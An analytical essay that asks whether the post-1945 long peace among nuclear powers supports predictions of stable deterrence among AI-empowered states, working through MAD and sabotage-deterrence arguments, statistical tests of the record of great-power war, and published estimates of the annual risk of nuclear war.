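# Does the nuclear long peace show that deterrence would hold among AI-empowered powers?

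## The claim to be judged, and the ideas it rests on

The great powers have not fought a direct, all-out war with one another since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. For most of that time the leading powers have held nuclear weapons, which no state has used in war since the American bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many strategists believe that no great power started an all-out war because nuclear weapons had made it too ruinous for everyone involved.

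The same record now turns up in arguments about artificial intelligence. The simplest version is that great powers with nuclear weapons have not fought an all-out war because each deterred the others, that great powers with very advanced AI will also deter one another, and that they can therefore be expected not to fight one either. Few people put it that baldly, but Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Allison, a Harvard political scientist, come fairly close in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They wrote that the lessons of nearly eight decades without great-power war "offer the best guidance available" to leaders facing AI, though they added that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are at least as significant as the similarities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, credit nuclear deterrence with averting war between superpowers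 for 70 years, and then ask whether AI will break that deterrence.

Comparisons of this kind have spread well beyond strategists. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds them everywhere in government rhetoric and policy debate, citing US energy secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Scholars use them too. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. One caution she collects from them is that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

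### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain by acting. The state making the threat needs the means to carry it out, and the other side has to believe that it would, which is often harder to achieve. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat credible when Russia could strike back. Nuclear deterrence therefore covers a fairly narrow range of acts, chiefly attacks that threaten a nuclear state's survival. Even if the long peace supports a sound inference about AI-empowered powers, that inference would only cover the same range of acts.

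The means of retaliation are a problem too, because an attacker can target the weapons themselves. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable so much of an enemy's arsenal that it cannot retaliate effectively. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. To secure it, Cold War planners spread their warheads across submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who could destroy one kind would still face the others. Submarines are especially hard to find, and *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, treats this as central to strategic stability. By 1962, according to Kissinger and Allison, US intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, the Soviet response might kill 62 million Americans.

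When both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can attack the other without bringing on its own destruction. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Both superpowers spent years trying to escape it before they accepted that they could not.

To illustrate the logic, suppose state A is deciding whether to launch a first strike on state B. If the strike disarms B, A gains 10. If B can still retaliate, A loses 100. If both wait, nothing changes. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

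| Illustrative payoff to A | B can retaliate | B cannot retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | −100 | +10 |
| A waits | 0 | 0 |

If the strike disarms B with probability p, attacking is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) to A on average, which beats waiting only when p is above 100/110, or about 91 percent. If retaliation were ten times as harmful, p would have to be above about 99 percent. A second strike therefore need not be certain to deter. A leader who thinks an attack has an 80 percent chance of working, for example, still does better by waiting.

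In the table, waiting is safe, but in a crisis it may not be. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B is about to launch a strike that would also cost A 100. Waiting is now worth −50 on average, and attacking beats it once p passes 50/110, about 45 percent. Fear alone halves the threshold for attacking, even though the weapons are the same. Strategists call this crisis instability, and it explains why the two superpowers promised to limit their own missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A good shield would have made its owner more tempted to strike first and the other side more afraid of a first strike.

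### Three claims from one record

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that many people expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Superintelligence is the vaguer idea, and the political scientist James Fearon calls "vastly exceeds" more a placeholder than a definition. He prefers to ask what such a system could not do.

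People draw on the long peace for at least three different claims about a world with such systems, and they often run them together.

The most modest claim is that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. States would keep deterring one another with their current weapons and threats, and AI would give nobody a dependable disarming strike or shield. Fearon defends this claim in a chapter of the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He argues that a disarming strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, with no chance to test the whole beforehand, while the defender could add decoys, hide more launchers and cut its command systems off from outside networks. He uses North Korea to illustrate the security an arsenal provides, since it is quite secure against invasion despite having a tiny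 economy and about 2 percent of China's population. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that AI could help an attacker locate submarines and missiles, or knock out command systems before the victim can respond. Fearon's case rests mostly on how weapons, sensors and organisations work and very little on the number of years without a war, so it could be right even if the long peace turned out to be weak evidence.

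A bolder claim is that countries will deter one another with AI as they did with nuclear arsenals. Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska make it in *The Technological Republic, in brief*, a 22-point manifesto that Fortune (2026) covered in April. They write that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and "a new era of deterrence built on A.I ...". Two points later they invoke the long peace, but they credit it to American power. If American power kept the peace, its length is weak evidence that rivals with arsenals of any sort deter each other. The manifesto also doesn't explain what an AI arsenal would threaten, or how the threat would survive an attack on the computers behind it. Hatz reports a more specific version from Seth Baum and co-authors, who suggested in 2022 that credible threats to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure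 could let rival AI powers coexist in relative peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on what stabilised the Cold War rivalry. They propose making a country's AI ecosystem resilient, which would deter attacks by leaving attackers little to gain.

Another claim is that threats of sabotage will deter a dash for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Time op-ed that introduced the strategy to general readers, explicitly appeals to the nuclear record. It describes mutual assured destruction (MAD) as a framework that "despite its flaws, prevented catastrophic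 conflict for decades" and predicts a parallel dynamic for AI.

The parallel is looser than it sounds, because under MAD each side deterred the other from using weapons that both already had, whereas a sabotage threat has to deter a state from building something. The nuclear age offers other precedents for that, and Hendrycks and colleagues mention two: Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. Nobody carried out either plan, and both countries became nuclear powers.

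The three claims can conflict, so a good argument for one may count against another, even where both cite the same eighty years of peace. If Fearon is right, a state that falls behind in AI is still protected against invasion, and so has less reason to risk a war by sabotaging the leader. Goldstein and Salib similarly conclude that as long as AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, though it may win many proxy wars. The sabotage claim is urgent mostly because of the opposite belief, that the winner could impose its will on everyone else. Karp and Zamiska argue that a new era is beginning because the atomic one is ending, which is hard to reconcile with nuclear deterrence surviving.

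### Two questions

Judging any of the three means asking how strongly the record supports nuclear deterrence and how much of that support carries over to states with advanced AI.

The historical question is open because deterrence, some other feature of the world after 1945, or luck could each explain the long peace. Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest historical analogue to the present, and they describe it as a time of "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck".

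Whether the lesson of the nuclear long peace carries over depends on the claim. If the claim is that nuclear deterrence survives, the weapons and the threat stay the same, and the doubt is whether a second strike stays secure. If the claim is that powers can deter one another with AI capabilities, the weapons change. If the claim is about sabotage, the act being deterred changes as well.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much such changes can matter by comparing a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI in a formal model. In the standoff, a state that waits survives if its second strike is credible, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the race, a worse disaster does not strengthen the reason to wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that whoever builds AGI creates a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which every state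 loses 1,000, for an expected loss of 100 each. Suppose also that B will build it whatever A does, and that A's joining in adds nothing to the danger. A then faces the same expected loss of 100 whether it races or waits. A disaster ten times worse would worsen both options equally, so it would not change how they compare. A's choice therefore depends on the prize, and in the model the runner-up gets almost nothing, because the first state to build an AGI that serves it dominates in every domain.

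Fearon disputes that last assumption. If the loser of the race still has a working nuclear arsenal, it has a good deal left, and the pressure to race eases. If the assumption holds, the horror of the outcome, which did much to restrain states under MAD, no longer restrains anyone.

A strong answer to one of the two questions cannot make up for a weak answer to the other, because the product of two probabilities is never larger than the smaller of them. If someone, again purely for illustration, is 95 percent sure that deterrence kept the nuclear peace, but gives only a 20 percent chance that, if so, the same mechanism would work between AI powers, the chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent. Even if further archival work removed every remaining doubt about the Cold War, that figure would rise only to 20 percent. If the estimates were instead 20 percent for the history and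 95 percent for the carry-over to AI, the product would still be 19 percent, and no likeness between AI and nuclear weapons, however close, could raise it above 20.

The 19 percent figure is only the probability that deterrence caused the long peace, as people usually say, and that it would work again among AI powers. It is not a forecast of peace, because AI powers might avoid war for reasons unrelated to deterrence, and an argument from engineering, like Fearon's, can add confidence that doesn't depend on the historical record.

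## What the record since 1945 contains and whether it is unusual

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. But people who appeal to the long peace often have a different record in mind, and that one has exceptions.

The eight decades since 1945 contain no failures of deterrence, one, or a few, depending on what counts as a failure. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and there couldn't have been one before the first Soviet test in August 1949. Great powers fought each other for centuries before 1945, and whether they have done so since depends on whether China was a great power in 1950, when it fought the United States in Korea. Two states with nuclear weapons have fought a war at least once, when India and Pakistan fought in 1999.

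The length of the record also depends on the starting date. Counting from 1945 gives 81 years, but only the United States had the bomb for the first four, so fear of nuclear retaliation did not restrain it then. Counting from 1949 gives 77 years with at least two nuclear powers, but the early Soviet arsenal was small, and an American first strike might have destroyed most of it on the ground. Mutual vulnerability developed gradually over the 1960s as both sides put missiles into hardened silos and submarines, and counting from the middle of that decade gives about 60 years.

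Someone who argues that AI powers will deter each other by assured retaliation can fairly cite only those 60 years. The later start makes the record look safer because it omits the most dangerous years, those of Korea, the Berlin crises and Cuba. The omitted years may also be more relevant to AI, since they show how rivals behaved while one side was ahead and the balance was still shifting.

### Cases that don't fit

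| Case | What happened | Which record it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | American, British and French troops fought China, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft | No great-power war, if China was a great power |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Two nuclear states fought over a river island and at other points on their border | No fighting between nuclear states, though too few died for it to count as a war |
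| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, and India fought for about two months to push them back | No war between nuclear states |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Four days of missile, drone and air strikes | No fighting between nuclear states, again below the usual threshold for a war |
| Israel, 1973 | Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces on land that Israel had occupied since 1967. Israel by most accounts already had nuclear weapons | None, but a nuclear arsenal did not prevent the attack |
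| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina seized islands held by Britain, a nuclear power | None, but as above |
| Kursk, 2024 | Ukrainian troops entered Russia, which had invaded Ukraine, and held territory there for months | None, but as above |

The Korean War matters most for the statistics, because whether great powers have fought each other since 1945 depends on how it is classified. The Correlates of War project, which keeps the data that most scholars of war use, classes China as a major power from 1950. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, therefore list Korea among the wars with major powers on both sides. They criticize the political scientist J. David Singer for excluding it by limiting his analysis to a "central system" of the superpowers and their European allies, a category that he had earlier said made no sense after the First World War. Korea is weaker evidence about mutual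 nuclear deterrence, since China had no bomb until 1964, but it does show that a great power without nuclear weapons was willing to attack the army of one that had them.

The line between a war and a clash is a convention. The Correlates of War project counts a conflict as a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the project's figure for the Falklands was once about 980, which drew a lot of criticism, and is now 1,000.

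Defenders of deterrence can reply that the fighting of 1969, 1999 and 2025 stayed limited because both sides had nuclear weapons. That may well be right, but it would mean that the weapons deterred escalation without preventing the initial attacks. The three attacks by non-nuclear states fit this pattern too, because none went as far as threatening the survival of the state attacked. Sabotaging a rival's data centres could be a limited attack of the same sort.

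### Quiet years and tested years

A threat can only deter someone who would otherwise act, so a year in which no leader wants to attack is no evidence that the threat works. Britain and France have both had nuclear weapons since 1960 and have not fought each other, and nobody credits deterrence for that. Siverson and Ward point out that the United States and Russia have also not fought a war since the founding of the United States in 1789, although American troops did intervene in the Russian civil war. More than 150 years of that peace passed before either country had a nuclear weapon, and for long stretches the two had territorial disputes and little trade, which often go with war.

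Suppose, for illustration, that leaders seriously considered a major attack in 10 of the 81 years. The record would then contain only ten tests of deterrence, and a run of ten successes is compatible with a much higher failure rate than a run of 81.

It is hard to say which years should be among the ten. If retaliation is certain enough, a leader may never consider attacking, and from the outside that year looks the same as one in which nobody had a motive. Excluding every calm year could therefore leave out years when deterrence worked, but counting them all as passed tests would greatly overstate its record.

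### The case for a real change

Nuclear weapons did not exist before 1945, so there is no earlier period to compare with the eighty years since then without a nuclear war. The dispute over whether the long peace is unusual is about great-power war, which has a record from before 1945.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis made the term "long peace" famous in 1986, 41 years into that peace. He wrote that the Cold War had produced the century's longest stretch of stability among the great powers, comparable to the longest in earlier centuries (quoted in International Policy Digest). He did not think the world had been peaceful, and he asked whether it was "stretching things a bit" to use the word "peace" for a time so full of limited wars, civil wars and ideological hatred (quoted in E-International Relations). He was struck that two hostile superpowers had gone through repeated crises without fighting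 each other. He attributed this to several causes, including the simplicity of a world with two dominant powers, nuclear weapons, spy satellites and unwritten rules of conduct.

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) places the long peace within a much longer trend. He finds four patterns in the data on wars: no cycles, a lot of randomness, a long rise in destructiveness that reversed after 1945, and a long decline in how often wars break out and how long they last. Lower destructiveness and lower frequency combine to produce the long peace.

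Pinker finds nothing in the data to support a cycle or an inexorable force that would bring war back. He therefore rejects critics' comparison of the optimist to a man who falls past the windows of a skyscraper and reports that all is well so far, because it assumes the ground is coming. He doesn't promise that the peace will last, since chance plays a part. Among the events that might break the trend, he named a conflict over Taiwan and an ageing Putin "swallowing a former Soviet republic or two". Russia has since tried this in Ukraine, and the great powers have still not fought each other directly.

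Pinker (2013), in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, dates the last fighting between great powers to the end of the Korean War in 1953. He writes that Western European countries started two new wars a year for six centuries and have started none since 1945. The claim about the period since 1945 holds only for wars among themselves, since Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956. Pinker concedes that only time will tell whether the decline is more than a fluke. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Braumoeller mainly objects that Pinker never ran a formal test that could distinguish a trend from noise.

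### A test on all wars between states

Clauset, a computer scientist, tested in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) whether a stationary process, one whose rules never change, could have produced the 95 wars between states in the Correlates of War data from 1823 to 2003. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) traces the idea to Lewis Fry Richardson, an English pioneer of weather forecasting who studied the statistics of war in the 1940s.

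The model describes when wars begin and how severe they are. New wars begin at a constant average rate, one every 1.91 years, however long the world has been at peace. The size of each war follows a power law, in which the probability of x battle deaths is proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>. Clauset estimates α at 1.53 for wars with 7,061 deaths or more. With that exponent, wars of at least 100,000 deaths are only about 3.4 times rarer than wars of at least 10,000, and the same ratio applies each time the threshold rises tenfold. Under this model, enormous wars are rare but always possible, and long runs of smaller wars between them are normal. Clauset checked both parts of the model against the data and could not distinguish the real wars from wars generated by the model.

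Clauset then looked at large wars, the deadliest quarter, which each had at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of those fell between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. To test how unusual this was, he kept the years in which the 95 wars began, gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times.

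About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. A period as violent as 1914–1939 occurred in about 11 percent. The long peace is therefore quite ordinary if the underlying risk of war does not change. In the same model, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in a given century is 43 percent.

The 62 percent figure is the chance of finding a quiet stretch anywhere in 181 years. The hypothesis that the atomic bomb changed the world fixes the starting date in advance, so the relevant chance is for that stretch alone. As a rough illustration, if large wars occurred at a constant rate of 24 in 181 years, we would expect about 8.5 in a 64-year period, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 15 percent. That is much lower than 62 percent, but not low enough to reject the constant-rate model by the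 usual statistical standards.

Clauset also calculated that the pattern would have to continue for at least another 100 years, and up to 140 in some versions of the model, to become statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. This assumes that a large war keeps occurring every 12.8 years. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled that out.

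The risk of large war may still have fallen. At the pre-1940 rate, 64 years would have produced about ten large wars. If the rate had halved in 1940, the expected number would have been about five, and five occurred. A halving fits the data very well, but no change also fits tolerably, and there were too few large wars to settle which is right. Clauset concludes that any shift cannot have been dramatic. In an interview for the Nautilus article *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said the wider evidence does look like a falling risk of large war among some nations, though nobody can yet confirm how far it has fallen.

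### A test on great-power wars alone

The result looks quite different if we count only wars with great powers on both sides. Siverson and Ward list nine between 1815 and 1945: the Crimean War, the Franco-Austrian war of 1859, the Austro-Prussian war of 1866, the Franco-Prussian war of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese war of 1904–05, the First World War, two border wars between Japan and the Soviet Union in 1938 and 1939, and the Second World War. The Korean War brings the total to ten.

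Nine wars in 130 years is about 0.069 a year. If wars kept starting at random at that rate, there would be 5.6 on average in 81 years, and the chance of none would be e<sup>−5.6</sup>, or about 0.4 percent. (If eight earlier wars are counted instead of nine, the chance is 0.7 percent.) In 1991 the political scientist Jack Levy reported a calculation, based on the previous five centuries, that put the probability of a 44-year peace among the leading states at about 0.5 percent.

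The figure depends heavily on the list used, as the illustrative table below shows. Every row assumes a constant rate, estimated from 1815–1945 and applied to the 81 years since.

| What counts (illustration) | Wars 1815–1945 | Wars since | Chance of a record at least this quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full list, leaving out Korea | 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| The full list with Korea | 9 | 1 | 2.4% |
| No wars fought in East Asia alone | 6 | 0 | 2.4% |
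| Each cluster of wars as one outbreak, with Korea | 4 | 1 | 29% |
| Wars that drew in all the great powers | 2 | 0 | 29% |

Counting Korea makes the record about six times less surprising. Leaving it out is defensible, but if the reason is that it was a peripheral war in Asia, the Russo-Japanese war and the two border wars should be left out too, and the result is again 2.4 percent.

Clustering matters more. Four of the nine wars fell between 1853 and 1871, and three more began between 1938 and 1941, while no great powers fought each other from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1904. Wars cluster because one can lead to the next and because the conditions behind them persist, and this leaves longer gaps than the constant-rate formula allows for. The fourth row counts the wars of 1853–71 as one outbreak and those of 1938–45 as another. That is about as much grouping as anyone could justify, and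 it makes the length of the present gap much less puzzling. But the longest gap before 1945 was 38 years, or 43 if the Russo-Japanese war doesn't count, and the present one has lasted 73 years even if it starts at the end of the Korean War.

The rate is also uncertain because it rests on nine events. A variant of the calculation does not use the rate. If nine wars were spread at random across the 211 years from 1815 to 2026, the chance that all nine would fall in the first 130 years is (130/211)<sup>9</sup>, or 1.3 percent. If Korea is counted as a tenth war, the chance that at most one would fall after 1945 is 5.7 percent, so a single disputed case moves the result across the usual 5 percent threshold.

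Siverson and Ward think even this overstates how unusual the peace is. The more great powers there are, the more pairs of them could go to war, and there were on average 19.9 such pairs a year from 1871 to 1913, against 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. By that measure, the earlier peace was more remarkable. The point has some force, but Clauset warns that pairs of states do not start wars independently of one another. The number of pairs also rose to 21 in 1991, and no great-power war followed.

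Their other argument is weaker. They find that pairs of major powers spent a total of 2,660 years at peace between 1816 and 2000, and that in 881 of those years the pair had already been at peace for at least 42 years without a break. They infer that a 42-year peace is not rare. But this method counts one long peace between two powers dozens of times, and it is much more common for one pair to stay at peace for 42 years than for every pair to do so at once.

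### Why the tests disagree

Clauset and Pinker disagree mostly because they count different wars. Clauset's data include Vietnam, the Iran–Iraq war and every other war between states, and he suggests that more fighting in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the calm in Europe. Pinker, replying to another critic, objected that the term "long peace" refers only to great powers and developed states. Only ten of the 95 wars in Clauset's data are great-power wars. If great-power wars had stopped for good in 1945, the average gap between new wars of all kinds would have lengthened only from 1.91 years to about 2.1, too little for a test on all wars to detect reliably. The change would show more clearly among the largest wars, but the data include only 24 of those.

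The narrower count is the relevant one for deterrence among AI powers, because nobody expects nuclear weapons to have prevented wars between states that had none. It is also easier to skew, since a scholar who already knows the outcome can choose the list, the starting date and how to treat Korea. The lowest figures in the table come from the choices that most favour finding a real change. They also start counting just after the largest war in history, which is when any quiet period would have begun. A fair reading is that great-power war has probably become less frequent since 1945, but the odds of this are well short of the hundreds to one that 0.4 percent might suggest.

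It is less clear that the drop came when the nuclear explanation predicts. Braumoeller looked for turning points in how often states used force against each other and met force in return, relative to their opportunities to do so. He told 80,000 Hours that he found no general decline over two centuries. The one clear break was a fall of more than half at the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers had already been able to destroy each other for more than twenty years. Some versions of his analysis also show a smaller fall at about the time of the Cuban missile crisis, which would fit an explanation based on mutual vulnerability much better. However, his data cover all states, so they are only indirect evidence about the great powers.

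## What eighty years without a failure say about the annual risk

Nuclear attacks are easier to count than great-power wars, and there has been no nuclear attack in the 77 years since the first Soviet test. How reassuring that is depends on the annual hazard, the probability that deterrence fails in a given year if it has not failed before.

If the hazard is the same number h every year, the chance of 77 years without a failure is (1 − h)<sup>77</sup>. At 10 percent a year, that chance is about 1 in 3,300, so the hazard was almost certainly lower. At 5 percent, it is about 2 percent. The usual upper limit is 3.8 percent a year, because any higher hazard would give a record this clean less than a 1-in-20 chance. The lower limit is zero, since a hazard of zero fits the record perfectly. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) did the same calculation for general conventional war after 66 years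 and got a range of 0 to 4.4 percent. Eleven more years without a failure have lowered the upper limit by about half a percentage point.

The record does little to distinguish between annual hazards below 3.8 percent. The chance of 77 years without a failure is 46 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a year and 93 percent if it is 0.1 percent. Someone who began by thinking these two hazards equally likely should now be only about 67 percent confident in the lower one. But over the next 20 years, the higher hazard implies an 18 percent chance of failure, compared with 2 percent for the lower one.

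### Best estimates from a count of zero

Seventy-seven years without a failure is not enough evidence to conclude that the annual risk is zero, which is the estimate we would get by dividing failures by years. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the count, which gives an estimate of 1/(77 + 2), or 1.3 percent a year.

The rule assumes a particular prior, or set of beliefs held before seeing the data. Laplace's prior treats every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which implies even odds of a nuclear war in the first year. Lundgren prefers the Jeffreys prior when nothing is known in advance. It puts more weight on risks near 0 and 100 percent, and it works like adding half a failure and half a success to the record. The estimate becomes 0.5/(77 + 1), or 0.64 percent. This is an average, raised by a small chance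 that the risk is much higher. Under the same prior, the true risk is as likely to be below 0.3 percent as above it.

Because nobody has observed a real failure, the numerator is only the imaginary failure that each method adds. Laplace's method adds one and the Jeffreys method adds half of one, which roughly halves the estimate, and nothing in the record can settle which choice is better. The definition of failure matters just as much. Counting the Kargil war of 1999, in which two nuclear states fought each other, as a failure doubles Laplace's figure to 2.5 percent and triples the Jeffreys figure to 1.9 percent.

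Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on how the record is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years and seen no earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. They disagree because they started from different priors without noticing. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance and the second gave it only 1/11. The nuclear record has the same problem. The chance of a failure in the next 77 years is 33 percent if the past 77 years are one trial, and 50 percent if each year is a trial.

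Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to treat failures as events that arrive in continuous time at an unknown rate λ, instead of dividing time into trials. They choose a prior proportional to 1/λ, which keeps the same form whether the unit is a year or a day. After S failures in T years, the chance of no failures in the next t years is (1 + t/T)<sup>−S</sup>. When S is zero, this equals 1, which would mean that a failure can never happen. They reject that as absurd and add one imaginary failure, so the chance of no failure becomes 1/(1 + t/T).

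For the nuclear record, this gives a risk of 1.3 percent for next year, 21 percent over 20 years and 50 percent over 77 years. The result no longer depends on the choice of unit, but it still depends on the imaginary failure. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and people who trust deterrence think they have such reasons.

### Longer periods

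If the hazard stays at h, the chance of at least one failure in t years is 1 − (1 − h)<sup>t</sup>. The table applies this formula to the figures above, purely as an illustration.

| Annual hazard | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.64% (Jeffreys) | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| 1.27% (Laplace) | 22% | 47% | 72% |
| 3.8% (upper bound) | 54% | 86% | 98% |

In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn (2026) uses the example in the first row to show that even a one-in-a-thousand chance adds up.

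The table treats each hazard as known. If the hazard is uncertain, compounding its average overstates the long-run risk, because each further year without a failure would lower the estimate. Under Laplace's prior, allowing for this cuts the 100-year risk from 72 percent to 56 percent, but the 20-year risk by only about two percentage points.

### One history with few tests

The sample is too small, as critics often object, but this weakens the forecasts more than the upper bound. The bound holds even if the hazard varied from year to year. The chance of a record without failure is roughly e raised to minus the sum of the yearly hazards. If that sum were above 3, the chance would be less than 5 percent, so the hazard probably averaged less than 4 percent a year over the 77 years. The weak step is using that past average to forecast the next 20 years.

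The danger was very uneven over time. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10 percent of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, although it made up 0.13 percent of the time. He still uses a constant rate for the future, because nobody can say when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for a forecast over a century, but not very informative about a particular decade. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and was now playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that would be a jump from about 1 percent a year to 17. Even at 17 percent, the chance of getting through three years is 58 percent, so three years without nuclear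 use is little evidence that he was wrong.

The years are not independent trials, either. Most of the leaders, weapons and alliances of 1975 were still in place in 1976, so the second year without a failure added little evidence. Bunn lists only four crises in which the world edged towards the brink: Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962, Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan in 2025. If deterrence failed in half of all such crises, it would still hold through four in a row one time in sixteen. Four crises in 77 years is about one every 19 years. If advanced AI brought one every two years, an annual risk estimated from the past would be far too low, even if each crisis were no more dangerous than before.

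There has also been only one history, and more years of it can't fully make up for that. Imagine that a coin toss in 1945 decided between a stable world order with no risk of nuclear war and a fragile one with a 5 percent risk each year. After 77 years without nuclear war, the chance that we got the stable order has risen from 50 to 98 percent. Now imagine that AI replaces this order and another toss decides whether the new one is stable or fragile. The chance that it is stable would be 50 percent again, because the record is evidence only about the old order.

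### How published estimates compare

Researchers have published estimates of the annual risk ranging from well under 0.1 percent to more than 2 percent. They use different methods, and many of them are estimating different events.

One way to estimate the annual risk is to multiply together estimates for each step that would lead to a war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out a 2008 calculation of this kind by Hellman, which covers only crises like the Cuban missile crisis. In it, events that could start such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year, and a third of them become one. The crisis then has a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that use has a 10 to 50 percent chance of escalating to full-scale war. The product is between 0.02 and 0.5 percent a year. The first two numbers come from the historical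 record, though from only three events. The other two are guesses, and they account for the whole 25-fold range.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a similar model to estimate the risk of a war that starts because the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The model combines the rate of false alarms with the chance that each level of command passes one up and the chance that a leader then launches. The median estimate is 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. The absence of nuclear war is evidence against the top of that range. *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) points out that a constant annual risk of 7 percent would have made a nuclear war 99 percent likely over the past 70 years.

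Lundgren added up the risks of nuclear war from crises, accidents and conventional wars that escalate. He put the chance of a nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War at 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year, after taking into account that none happened. When he halved or doubled his ten main assumptions, the estimate fell to 16 percent if every change was optimistic and rose to 95 percent if every change was pessimistic.

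Hellman has since moved to a simpler argument that gives a risk of about 1 percent a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He rules out 10 percent because the world would probably not have survived this long. He rules out 0.1 percent because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before a war became likely. At one major crisis every 66 years, that period would include about fifteen crises, and he doubts that the world would survive them all. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), he reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he had asked informally agreed with both limits.

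The record sets an upper limit on the annual risk, but the lower limit depends on how dangerous a crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between 1 in 3 and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Fifteen such crises would almost certainly produce a war if each carried a 1 in 3 risk, but the chance would be only 14 percent if each carried a 1 in 100 risk. With Bundy's figure, an annual risk of 0.1 percent is no longer implausible.

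Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) combined several kinds of evidence to estimate the annual risk at 1.1 percent for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. Rethink Priorities calls its results "deceptively precise". The second figure equals the simple average of three inputs: 0.9 percent from Barrett and colleagues, 0.24 percent from a survey of security experts, and 0.01 percent from forecasters with good track records. The highest is 90 times the lowest, so the average mostly reflects the highest. The inputs for the first figure include a base rate of one nuclear war in 74 years, but that war was the Second World War, which came before nuclear deterrence existed.

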